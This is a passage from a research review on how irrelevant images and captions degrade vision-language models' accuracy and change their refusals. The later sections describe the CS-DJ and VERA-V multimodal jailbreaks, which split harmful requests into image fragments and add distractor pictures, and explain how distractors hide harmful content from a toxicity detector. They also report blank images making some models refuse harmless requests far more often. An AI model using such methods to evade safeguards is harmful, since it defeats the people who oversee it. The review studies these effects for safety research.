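| Benchmark | Relevant picture alone | With five black pictures | With five distractors | With five distractors, relevant picture named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 87.7 | 86.0 | 67.7 | 79.3 |
| CV-Bench | 78.3 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| MIMIC | 74.6 | 70.6 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| BLINK | 64.8 | 63.7 | 58.8 | 54.5 |
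| What'sUp | 97.1 | 94.5 | 74.1 | 85.5 |
| Average | 80.5 | 78.1 | 67.4 | 69.7 |

MIMIC is the exception, since black pictures caused about three quarters of Qwen2.5-VL's small loss there. All three models lost the most on What'sUp, between 23 and 32 points.

The control shows that length alone does little harm, but it gives less evidence about which content is harmful. A black picture is empty and easy to dismiss, whereas the real distractors mostly came from the same source as the relevant picture and looked as if they might contain the answer. The researchers chose the distractors at random and acknowledge that the effect of particular properties remains an open question.

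### Telling the model which picture matters

A model might lose accuracy because it uses the wrong picture. To test this, Huynh and colleagues asked each model to identify the relevant picture among five distractors, a task where guessing would be right 17% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly 82% to 99% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 52% to 84% for InternVL3 and 26% to 34% for LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-OneVision tended to choose the second picture regardless of where the relevant one was. Poor selection may explain much of LLaVA-OneVision's loss of accuracy, but it can't explain most of Qwen2.5-VL's.

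Naming the relevant picture in the prompt recovered, on average, only 2.3 of the 13.1 points of accuracy that Qwen2.5-VL had lost. The researchers conclude that distractors interfere even when the prompt identifies the relevant picture. But the effect varied by benchmark. Naming the picture recovered about half of the loss on CLEVR and What'sUp, and it lowered accuracy on the other three.

The prompt naming the relevant picture probably caused some of the errors itself. With a single distractor, using it lowered CV-Bench accuracy from 74.1% to 66.4%, a drop that is hard to attribute to clutter. The prompt also worded the answer-format instruction differently, and the researchers never tested it with one picture alone, so its own effect on accuracy is unknown. Distractors still seem to interfere after the model is told which picture to use, since accuracy on CLEVR and What'sUp stayed 8 and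 12 points below their clean scores. The 2.3-point figure probably understates how much knowing the right picture helps.

Removing the distractors worked much better. When Qwen2.5-VL selected the right picture and was then given only that one, its accuracy returned to the clean level.

### A fixed amount of attention, divided more ways

Huynh and colleagues measured how much of the attention in Qwen2.5-VL goes to images from the position that produces the answer. Averaged over the layers, this share rose from 3.6% with one image to 5.1% with six, although there were six times as many image tokens. The whole increase occurred in the first four layers.

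The question's tokens gave images more attention, between 10% and 15%, and this percentage also barely changed with the number of distractors. But the relevant image's share of that attention fell from about 0.6 with one distractor to about 0.3 with five, or from about 8% to about 4% of a question token's total attention.

Softmax tends to produce this dilution, although the relevant image still received more than an even share of attention after the early layers.

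### Blocking the distractors' links

To test whether this loss of attention affects the answer, the researchers ran attention knockouts on two sets of questions. The first set contained the 2,323 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly without distractors but incorrectly with five. The second contained 4,118 questions that it answered correctly both with and without the distractors, to check whether a knockout itself causes errors. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0. All figures below are percentages, and the last column is for layers 9–17.

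| Blocked links | Repaired, layers 0–8 | Repaired, layers 9–17 | Repaired, layers 18–27 | Repaired, all layers | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From distractors to everything else | 34 | 56 | 7 | 76 | 5 |
| From distractors to the text after the pictures | 19 | 47 | 7 | 57 | 5 |
| From distractors to the answer position | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Into every picture from whatever came before it | 29 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 57 |

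Blocking the links to the text in layers 9–17 corrected roughly 1,090 wrong answers and made about 210 correct ones wrong. This had most of the effect of a complete block in the same layers, and the complete block also corrected 92% of the answers that this one corrected. The direct links to the answer position had little effect at any depth.

These results suggest that content from the distractors follows a two-step route to the answer. It first reaches the question's tokens, mainly in the middle layers. The answer position then picks it up from those tokens, since its attention to the question peaks in layer 14, at 46%. By the late layers the content has already moved, so blocking the distractors no longer helps much. More than half of the 2,323 questions came from CLEVR, but the repair rate for this route was between 44% and 54% on every benchmark.

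The paper's explanation is that distractor content contaminates the text's representations, but the attention knockout can't quite establish this. Setting some attention weights to zero increases the others, so the question's tokens lose the distractor content and also get more from the relevant image. Either change could correct the answer. The results with black images support contamination only if those images received as much attention as real distractors did, and checking this would require measuring attention to the black images too.

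The last row of the table tests a mask from MIMIC that restricts the exchange of information between images. It did badly here, but the test was harsh. The mask also stopped the images from attending to the start of the prompt, including the first token, where models often place spare attention. It was designed for use during fine-tuning, so that the model could adapt to it. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned with the mask might fail under it even if links between images contribute to distraction.

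A complete block at every layer still left 24% of the answers wrong. These remaining errors may have occurred because the distractors still shifted the positions of later tokens and left markers between the pictures.

### Training for consistent answers

A knockout requires information about which images are irrelevant, which a deployed model usually lacks. Huynh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to give the same answer with and without distractors. They used 12,708 multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes, science diagrams, medical images and geometry, none of them from the five test benchmarks. Each question appeared with zero, one, two, four and eight distractors. They trained only small matrices added to the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged.

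Let p₀ be the model's probabilities for the answer options with no distractors, and p_n its probabilities with n distractors. The training loss was

L = L_CE + (λ/4) Σₙ KL(p₀ ‖ pₙ), for n = 1, 2, 4, 8,

where L_CE is the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, λ sets the strength of the second term, and

KL(p₀ ‖ pₙ) = Σₐ p₀(a) log [p₀(a) / pₙ(a)].

The KL term is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the model gave two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 without clutter and 0.5 each with clutter, the term would be 0.19. Training treats p₀ as fixed, so it can't lower the penalty by making the model less confident in its answers without clutter.

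The table gives circular accuracy, in percent, averaged over the five benchmarks. The version with the consistency penalty uses λ = 1, the best of the four values tried.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL | No distractors | Five distractors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 70.7 | 51.4 | 19.3 |
| Trained on cluttered examples | 72.0 | 64.1 | 7.9 |
| Same, with the mask between pictures | 72.8 | 63.0 | 9.8 |
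| Same, with the consistency penalty instead | 74.8 | 67.0 | 7.8 |

The full method gained about 16 points with five distractors, and ordinary training on the same cluttered examples accounted for nearly 13 of them. The penalty added 2.9 points with five distractors and 2.8 with none, so it made the model more accurate in general but barely reduced the drop caused by clutter. The penalty helped most clearly on MIMIC, where ordinary training lowered circular accuracy from 62.7% to 55.3% with five distractors and adding the penalty raised it to 64.6%.

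The gain also varied widely by task. CLEVR rose from 36.4% to 79.5% with five distractors and accounted for more than half of the average improvement, while CV-Bench gained 4.5 points.

Training shifted the question tokens' attention from the distractors to the relevant image, mostly in layers 9–17. This is consistent with the knockout results, particularly since the loss has no attention term. The same shift appeared without the consistency penalty, so it came from training on examples with distractors.

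### Irrelevant objects inside one picture

*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) puts the distractors inside the relevant picture. Its benchmark, Idis, has two parts. In the first, an image editor adds one to four objects to a photograph, and a model chooses which of nine classes the original object belongs to. The added objects can suggest the right answer (a birdcage beside a bird), a wrong one (a birdcage beside a car) or neither (a suitcase). The second part uses mathematics problems with extra figures, tables or handwriting in a blank area next to the diagram.

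The experiments used four open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors increased. In the photographs, objects that suggested another class lowered accuracy the most, while objects that fitted the right class lowered it little or not at all. In the mathematics problems, unrelated tables lowered accuracy the most, and distractors after the first had relatively little further effect.

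The original photographs were 224 pixels on a side, and the edited ones were 1,024. Bae and colleagues found in a separate test that very low resolution hurts accuracy, so the higher resolution of the edited images may have hidden some of the harm from the first distractor. Comparisons between one and four distractors avoid this problem.

Irrelevant sentences in the typed question made the models reason for longer, but distractors in the picture did not. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL's reasoning grew from an average of 2,558 words with one such sentence to 3,181 with four. At least 95% of its chains of reasoning mentioned the added sentences, but only about a quarter mentioned the added figures.

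The model was wrong more often when it wrote more about the distractors. Bae and colleagues used a language model to list the features mentioned in each chain of reasoning and label each as belonging to the main object or a distractor. On the photographs, Qwen3-VL was over 97% accurate when less than 20% of these features belonged to distractors, and almost always wrong when more than half did. This doesn't show which came first, because a model that has already reached a wrong answer based on a distractor will naturally write about that distractor. In a follow-up test, accuracy rose when the researchers blocked the final answer's attention to the words about distractors and fell when they blocked its attention to the words about the main object, so the written reasoning had some influence on the answer.

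Asking the models to identify the main object first and reason only from its features raised accuracy on the photographs by at most about one point.

### Whether the two attention studies agree

Bae and colleagues also measured attention, using Qwen3-VL on the mathematics problems. The image received 0.96% of the attention from the model's output tokens with no distractor, 2.04% with one, and between 1.65% and 1.76% with two to four. They conclude that distractors in an image stop competing for attention after the first. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, each added picture took attention from the relevant one.

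These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Bae and colleagues measured attention to the image as a whole, without separating the original diagram from the distractors, so the diagram could get less and less attention while the total stayed constant. Huynh and colleagues found that the total stayed nearly constant while the relevant picture's share fell.

How each team added distractors also matters. Every extra picture in Huynh and colleagues' experiment added image tokens. In Idis, the image grew only once, when the blank area was added with the first distractor. This raised the image tokens' share of the input from 8.8% to about 13.3%, where it stayed however many figures the area contained. With no further tokens, there was little reason to expect total attention to grow.

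Bae and colleagues attribute most of the first jump to the larger image. If attention had grown in proportion to the number of tokens, it would have reached about 1.45%. That increase would account for slightly less than half of the rise to 2.04% and about two thirds of the rise seen with two to four distractors. The standard errors are as high as 0.25 points, so the difference between 2.04% and the later values may be noise.

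The two teams also studied different tokens. Huynh and colleagues found the most important route in the question's tokens, before the model writes anything. Bae and colleagues studied the tokens written afterwards, where about 90% of attention went to the reasoning so far. They warn that their measurement would miss information that has already passed into other tokens. The closest match in Huynh and colleagues' study is the answer position, where blocking direct links from distractors repaired only 3% of the answers. That figure may not apply to reasoning models, because a model can attend to the image many more times during a long chain of reasoning than during a one-letter answer. Running the same knockouts on Idis, counting attention to the diagram and to the distractors separately, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

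### Does longer reasoning help?

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with their ordinary versions. Their benchmark, Distract-Bench, has 506 pictures with questions, most of which need some reasoning. An image generator added true but irrelevant information to each picture, and people then checked that the right answer had not changed.

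The extra information lowered the accuracy of the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL by 6.3 points. Five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points. The ordinary Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points, and its reasoning version lost 4.0. GPT-4o lost 7.5 points and GPT-5 lost 3.6.

Under noise, blur and similar damage, the reasoning models kept on average 1.3 points more of their accuracy than the ordinary models did on the same 506 questions. With the irrelevant information, they kept 5.0 points less. The additional reasoning training seems to have made the models more likely to use the wrong evidence, while leaving their visual perception about as robust as before.

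This evidence is fairly strong for Qwen2.5-VL and weaker for Qwen3-VL. If a tenth of a model's answers changed between the two versions of the pictures, the standard error would be about 1.4 points for its accuracy drop and about 2 points for the difference between two such drops. The gap of 2.8 points between the Qwen3-VL versions could therefore be due to chance. The five reasoning models based on Qwen2.5-VL all did worse than the original, but they share one baseline, so they aren't five independent comparisons. GPT-5 lost less accuracy than GPT-4o, but those two models differ in far more than their reasoning.

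Wrong answers mentioned the distractor much more often than right ones. GPT-5 mentioned it in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that distractors enter the reasoning and lead to errors. That is probably true in some cases, but GPT-5 gave about 57 wrong answers that mentioned the distractor, and adding distractors increased its errors by only about 18. Unless the distractors also corrected many answers, GPT-5 would have missed many of those 57 questions anyway, perhaps because a model is more likely to try using the distractor when it can't solve a hard question.

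### Irrelevant captions

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Moground*, studied the reverse case, where the picture contains the answer and the text is irrelevant. They built a dataset from captioned photographs, charts, paintings and medical scans. One of two closed models wrote multiple-choice questions about each picture, then tried to answer them from the picture alone, the caption alone, and both. A visual question stayed in the dataset only if the model answered it correctly with the picture alone and with both, but not with the caption alone. This rule and the matching one for questions about captions removed about three quarters of the candidates.

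Seven open models answered visual questions from the picture alone and with captions added. The captions turned 3.4% to 13.6% of the correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model. They also corrected some wrong answers, so overall accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points.

As with the black pictures, the researchers tested a control, replacing the caption with other text of equal length. Averaged over the models, the true caption turned 7.8% of the right answers wrong, compared with 5.8% for a caption from another picture, 5.6% for the true caption with its words shuffled, and 3.6% for empty filler sentences. Content therefore matters for text too, but filler had nearly half the effect of the true caption, while black pictures caused only about a quarter of the loss in Huynh and colleagues' experiment. The two fractions are not strictly comparable, because the caption study counts only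 answers that got worse, and any change to the input will flip a few borderline answers.

Models that were worse at answering from the picture alone changed more of their right answers. Across 70 combinations of model, type of material and direction of distraction, the correlation between accuracy and distraction was −0.90. Part of this relation is automatic. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, so that its accuracy is

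A = k + (1 − k)/4.

InternVL3 was 88% accurate, which gives k = 0.84, so lucky guesses would make up about 5% of its right answers. LLaVA-1.5 was 46% accurate, which gives k = 0.28, so the share would be 39%. Lucky guesses are easily overturned, so a weaker model will change more answers even if captions have no special influence on it. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that the model's preference for the right option over the next best, measured before they added the caption, was a good predictor of which answers would change.

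Irrelevant pictures can also disrupt answers that come from text. On exam-style reading questions, adding an unrelated photograph turned 0.7% to 8.8% of right answers wrong. Photographs in this test clearly disrupted four of the seven models more than captions did in a matching test of visual questions. Models apparently don't favour text over images in general, although Deng and colleagues found that they do when the text contradicts a picture.

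A harder test used only 125 captions, each written by a person to make a wrong option tempting. Two frontier systems, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, changed 9.1% and 11.7% of their right answers, compared with an average of 27.4% for the open models. Older models raise that average considerably. The 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 each changed 11.3%, about the same as the frontier systems.

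Telling the open models that the caption might be irrelevant did not help, and asking them to reason step by step raised the average rate of changed answers on the main test questions from 7.6% to 12.0%. This agrees with the Distract-Bench results, although prompting a model to reason is different from training it to reason. Fine-tuning worked better. Zhou and colleagues trained each model on visual questions with the caption either missing or rewritten to support a wrong option, then added half of the resulting weight change to the original model. The rate of changed answers fell by 51% on the main test questions, 47% on the hand-written captions and 29% on questions from other benchmarks. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by an average of 0.1 points.

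### Visible objects that models leave out

Models can also fail to mention clutter that a user would want to know about. In a well-known psychology experiment, many people who were counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Shin (2026) ran a similar test on four models in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, adding a yellow star or a faint disc to 12 chest images, in two positions each, for a total of 48 pictures. The models either counted the pairs of ribs or described everything in the picture.

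When counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned the star or the disc, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the star in 50% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. When describing everything in the picture, the four models mentioned the star in 79% to 96% of cases. They could evidently detect the star in most pictures, and Shin concludes that the narrow task limited what they reported.

The instruction to describe everything also asked for "anything unexpected or artificial", which is a strong hint. With that instruction, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of the pictures that had none. A plain request for a description would probably have produced a smaller gap. The image set was also small, and Shin later found that it included two repeated images and two that were not X-rays. Excluding them did not change the direction of any result.

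A model may omit the star simply because the user asked only for a rib count. Even so, the omission shows that a written answer is a poor guide to which parts of a picture a model has registered. Similarly, the added figures in Idis lowered accuracy although most chains of reasoning never mentioned them. Shin's test does not establish whether the star changed the rib counts.

Shin tested larger models only with typed descriptions of scans. When asked about a lung nodule, GPT-5 never mentioned a second, life-threatening finding in the replies that could be scored, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely did. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, even when instructed to report only the nodule.

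## Experiments on irrelevant images and refusal

Irrelevant pictures make models less accurate on ordinary questions, so they might also stop a model from recognizing that a request is harmful. Two attacks, CS-DJ and VERA-V, add irrelevant pictures for this purpose. Their papers attribute part of the attacks' success to distraction, but neither tests that explanation directly. A later study of blank images came closer to testing it and found that an irrelevant image can make a model refuse either more or less often.

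### The distraction hypothesis

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking*, proposed the distraction hypothesis, that complex images make the input's tokens more varied, which gives the model more to process and weakens its defences. Their attack, CS-DJ, splits a harmful request into sub-questions, renders these as pictures and adds irrelevant photographs.

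The experiments tested the parts of the attack on GPT-4o with the 750 harmful requests from HADES, making one attempt per request. A classifier trained on human judgements labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Request in the image | Irrelevant pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | None | 3.2 |
| Split | None | 18.8 |
| Split | Random noise | 20.0 |
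| Split | One photograph, repeated | 24.7 |
| Split | Similar photographs | 32.5 |
| Split | Contrasting photographs | 43.7 |

If the conditions are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between two split conditions is 2.0 to 2.5 points. The 1.2-point gain with noise could easily be chance, but the gains with photographs are too large for that.

The noise condition controls for text size and input length. The irrelevant pictures share one image with the written sub-questions, so adding them may make the text smaller and harder to read, and Song and colleagues found that partly legible text can raise compliance. Noise takes up the same space but barely changed the result, so smaller text and longer input can't explain much of the gain from photographs, and the content of the photographs must matter.

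The same result fits poorly with the hypothesis as worded, because random noise varies greatly from pixel to pixel. Yang and colleagues reply that noise contains little information. "Complexity" would then have to mean something like the number of different recognisable things in the picture, which they did not measure separately.

They did try to measure distraction with CLIP. If v₁ to v_N are the vectors of the original request and the irrelevant pictures, the distraction distance is

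D = Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖.

The summed distance was 399 for the repeated photograph, 1,379 for the similar pictures and 1,879 for the contrasting ones, the same order as the success rates. But the sum grows with the number of pictures, whatever they show. The request and nine pictures form 90 ordered pairs, while the request and three pictures form only 12. At the contrasting set's average distance of about 21 per pair, three contrasting pictures would score about 250, well below the repeated photograph's 399. Yet three contrasting pictures succeeded more often than the repeated photograph, at 31.6%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure tracks success only when they vary one thing at a time.

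The gap between similar and contrasting photographs may also be partly due to how closely they resembled the harmful request. CLIP selected the contrasting photographs to be unlike both the request and each other. The similar ones presumably came from reversing this rule, which would bring them closer to the harmful topic. That resemblance may have made GPT-4o more likely to refuse.

Much of the attack's success comes from splitting the request, even without irrelevant images. Splitting raised the success rate from 3.2% to 18.8%, and a finer split raised it to 29.9%, about the same as the original split with three contrasting photographs. The researchers call splitting "structured distraction", but it also changes what the model reads. A sub-question can look more innocent than the whole request, so a model could miss the request's purpose without being distracted.

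One ablation came closer to manipulating attention by adding a typed instruction that points the model towards the irrelevant pictures. This raised the success rate from 39.7% to 43.7%, an increase of about 1.6 standard errors, which fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence. Yang and colleagues did not measure attention. They also did not test harmless requests, which could have shown whether GPT-4o had become worse at recognising harm or just more willing to answer.

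### Distractors in a combined attack

VERA-V also shows the model irrelevant pictures, but adds written words and a diffusion-generated scene that a language model revises after each failed attempt. Liao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on 50 harmful requests, removing or replacing parts of the image. They also ran a separate toxicity detector on the images. Both columns in the table are percentages.

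| Contents of the image | Attack success | Flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Words and generated scene, no distractors | 65 | 68 |
| Distractors and two generated scenes | 34 | 20 |
| Distractors and one piece of text | 66 | 29 |
| Distractors and two pieces of text | 70 | 34 |
| Distractors, words and generated scene | 80 | 27 |

The distractors' contribution is the difference between 65% and 80%. Treating the two conditions as unpaired, its standard error is

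√(0.65 × 0.35/50 + 0.80 × 0.20/50) = 0.088,

so the difference of 15 points is about 1.7 standard errors. A paired comparison might be more precise, because both conditions used the same requests, but it would need the results for each request. The attacking model also searches afresh for each kind of image, so luck in the search adds uncertainty that the formula omits.

Distractors had a much clearer effect on the detector, reducing the share of flagged images by 41 points, or about 4.5 standard errors. This shows that distractors can hide harmful content from a detector that inspects the whole image. But the detector is a different model from the one under attack, Qwen2.5-VL, whose refusals may not depend on the same cues.

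Without written words, the attack succeeded only 34% of the time, so distractors and generated scenes have little effect without text containing the request. Liao and colleagues also conclude that distractors alone cannot produce the gains.

Their evidence about attention is a set of maps from the model's final layer for one example, a request for political propaganda. With two pieces of text, attention concentrated on the writing. With two generated scenes, attention spread widely, and with one of each, it stayed partly on the writing. They call this "direct mechanistic evidence" that the attack fragments attention.

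One example can't support that conclusion, and the comparison varies the text and scenes instead of removing the distractors. The final layer is also a poor place to look, because Huynh and colleagues found on ordinary questions that content from distractors had mostly moved into the text tokens before the late layers. The maps don't fit a simple version of the hypothesis either, because the least successful kind of image had the most scattered attention. Liao and colleagues say this is because the model could no longer identify the instruction. If so, scattered attention can help or hurt an attack, and the maps don't show at what point it stops helping and starts hurting.

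### Sensitivity and the refusal threshold

A model that refuses fewer harmful requests may have become worse at telling them from harmless ones, or more willing to answer all requests. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty.

The method assumes that each request gives the model some internal impression of harm, and that the model refuses when the impression exceeds a certain level. Harmful requests produce stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ and the criterion c are then

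d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. The criterion is the refusal threshold, and a lower value means that the model refuses more of both. To avoid infinite values when a rate is 0 or 1, the researchers add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each number of requests. They report the shift

Δ = c(text only) − c(with image),

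which is positive when the image makes the model stricter.

For example, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of harmful and 40.0% of harmless requests sent as text only, which gives d′ = 1.53 and c = −0.52. With a blank image, the rates rose to 96.8% and 74.1%, which lowered the criterion by 0.73 and d′ by 0.34. The model refused much more readily and was slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Measuring only harmful requests would have made this look like a modest improvement in safety.

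System prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message, also affect the model's refusal threshold more than its sensitivity, or ability to recognise harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt. The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in the criterion, which measures the threshold, that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for sensitivity. The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering.

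### What a blank image does

Zhang and colleagues sent each model 655 harmful requests and the 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding ones, first as text alone and then with a plain white picture. None of the requests mentioned an image. Five of the 17 models have an optional reasoning mode, which the team tested both on and off, giving 22 settings in all.

The blank image clearly shifted the threshold (the 95% interval excluded zero) in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. The table gives refusal rates in percent for ten settings, with the threshold shifts for a blank image and for one ordinary photograph.

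| Setting | Harmless, text | Harmless, blank | Harmful, text | Harmful, blank | Shift, blank | Shift, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL Thinking | 5.8 | 23.0 | 71.0 | 89.2 | +0.76 | +0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0 | 74.1 | 90.1 | 96.8 | +0.73 | +0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5 | 15.6 | 76.9 | 92.5 | +0.69 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary version | 50.3 | 77.6 | 96.9 | 98.5 | +0.52 | +0.53 |
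| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | 56.8 | 71.9 | 87.2 | 95.4 | +0.48 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.6 | 42.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Pixtral 12B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 48.2 | 23.8 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 50.8 | 27.8 | 97.5 | 93.4 | −0.54 | −0.49 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | 20.9 | 4.8 | 61.8 | 29.3 | −0.85 | −0.66 |
| MiMo-VL, reasoning on | 22.9 | 3.0 | 90.7 | 71.0 | −0.95 | −0.92 |

The count of 17 clear shifts is fairly robust. With stricter intervals that allow for 22 comparisons, 16 shifts remained clear. A second judge found 18 clear shifts. Sixteen were clear under both judges, and each shift went in the same direction under both.

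Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests usually moved together. In all 14 settings where both changed clearly, they changed in the same direction. The threshold, c, changed more than d′ in 16 of the 22 settings. This is a demanding comparison, because c averages the two z values while d′ subtracts one from the other. The change in c can be larger only if both z values move in the same direction and neither moves more than three times as far as the other.

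A pure threshold shift still doesn't describe every model. Pixtral is the clearest exception. Its refusal rate halved on harmful requests but hardly changed on harmless ones, so d′ fell by 0.75. Across all settings, d′ clearly fell in eight and clearly rose in three.

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. The two LLaVA models have the same design but moved in opposite directions, so their training must matter. Reasoning has no consistent effect. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B became looser and the ordinary version stricter, but both versions of Kimi-VL became stricter.

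In the models that became stricter, attaching an unrelated photo to a legitimate question makes a refusal more likely, by as much as 34 percentage points with a blank image. In the models that became looser, refusal of harmful requests fell by up to 32.5 points. The judge did not assess whether the resulting answers were harmful, so this drop is an upper limit on what an attacker gains.

### Photographs, image size and filler text

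Replacing the blank image with one photograph gave almost the same shifts. Across the 22 settings, the shifts with the blank image had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the single photograph and 0.93 with those from twenty different photographs, each shown with a twentieth of the requests. The image content did affect a few models. GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off shifted by −0.05 with the blank image and −0.54 with the twenty photographs, while Kimi-VL Instruct shifted by +0.64 and +0.12, respectively.

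The size of the image mattered less than its presence. The researchers tested smaller and larger blank images, and sets of four small ones, in 17 settings. In the 15 settings that had shown a clear shift, none of the 54 tests reversed its direction. Twelve settings allowed an image smaller than the standard one, and in 11 of them it produced at least 77% of the standard shift. Qwen3-VL-2B shifted by 0.76 with 194 image tokens and by 0.77 with 3,074. Size had more effect on MiMo-VL, which with reasoning off shifted by −0.74 with 254 tokens and by −1.22 with 4,017.

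To check whether any longer input would do the same, the team replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same number of tokens. In 9 of the 15 settings, the filler moved the threshold far less than the image did, and in two it moved the threshold in the opposite direction. In the remaining four, which come from Gemma 3, InternVL3.5 and MiMo-VL, the filler had about as much effect as the image or more. For those models, the effect of the image can't be separated from the effect of the added length.

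The filler usually came before the request and the image after it, so position might have explained the difference in their effects. When the researchers put the filler where the image had been, the image still had a clearly larger effect in 10 of 12 settings.

### How the image reaches the decision

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so an image that follows the request cannot change the request's vectors at any layer. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order, so the image must act through the later tokens that close the user's turn and begin the answer.

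An attention knockout tested this route in five models. It left the image tokens in the input but stopped every position after the image from attending to them. The table gives refusal rates in percent. Qwen3-VL-8B here is the ordinary version, and MiMo-VL has its reasoning turned off.

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6 | 19.9 | 52.7 |
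| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3 | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |
| Kimi-VL Instruct, harmless | 10 | 26 | 17 |

The block moved refusal back towards its text-only level in every row and overshot it in MiMo-VL. The change for Kimi-VL was uncertain because that test had only 100 requests. In Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking the first, second or third quarter of the layers alone lowered refusal by 10 to 15 points, while blocking only the last quarter had no clear effect.

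Some of the remaining differences cannot come from the image's content. When the image followed the request and all later attention to it was blocked, MiMo-VL and Qwen3-VL-8B could not use the image, yet their refusal rates on harmless requests were 9 or 10 percentage points higher than with text alone. The image tokens still shift the positions of later tokens, and blocking attention may itself disturb the model. For LLaVA, the image comes before the request, so the test can't distinguish whether the image changed how the model read the request or changed its final decision.

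The researchers also examined a refusal signal, a direction in the last input token's vector that separates requests a model will refuse from those it will answer. They estimated how the signal relates to refusal using text-only requests, then used that relationship to predict how the image would affect refusal of harmless requests. The signal accounted for 56% of the change in refusal in Qwen3-VL-8B and 81% in LLaVA Clean. In MiMo-VL, it shifted in the expected direction, but the predicted change in refusal was twice the actual change. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, refusal changed but the signal did not.

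The strongest causal test used Qwen3-VL-8B and 100 harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average change that the blank image made to the last input token's vector at a middle layer. Adding this change to text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it from requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Adding or subtracting a random vector of the same size changed refusals by 5 or fewer, and neither change was clear. Altering one token's vector thus reproduced about half of the image's effect.

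A random direction is a weak control, however, because many directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have no particular effect. The average change caused by filler text would be a better comparison. The test also covers only one model, and it leaves out harmful requests because the model already refused 97 of 100 of them with or without the image.

### Whether refusal depends mainly on the text

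Li and colleagues concluded from their study of refusal neurons that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues present their results as disproving this, but the two sets of results conflict less than that suggests.

Li and colleagues also tried blank images, but with harmful requests that models already tended to refuse. Refusal rates for their ten models changed by between −7 and +10 points. A threshold shift is harder to detect when the refusal rate is already high, because a shift of 0.5 raises a 50% rate to 69% but a 97% rate only to 99%. Both teams tested Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and for harmful requests they found changes in the same direction and of nearly the same size.

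The word "primarily" also allows for some effect of the image. In Zhang and colleagues' text-only results, d′ between harmful and harmless requests was between 0.94 and 2.54. The blank image moved the threshold by 0.42 on average and by 0.95 at most. The text therefore usually matters more, even though the harmless requests were chosen because they sound risky. In LLaVA Clean the two effects were closer, at 1.11 for the text and 0.85 for the image. These results show that the image has an effect worth considering, but they don't show that it matters as much as the request.

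### Four explanations compared

The attacks and the blank-image results suggest four explanations for how an irrelevant image could change refusal. They make different predictions.

| Explanation | Harmful requests | Harmless but risky-sounding requests | What should matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided attention | Refused less | Refused less or unchanged | Amount of irrelevant material, including text |
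| Shifted threshold | Refused more or less, depending on the model | Same direction as harmful ones | Presence of an image |
| Unfamiliar input | Refused less | No clear prediction | Difference from the refusal training examples |
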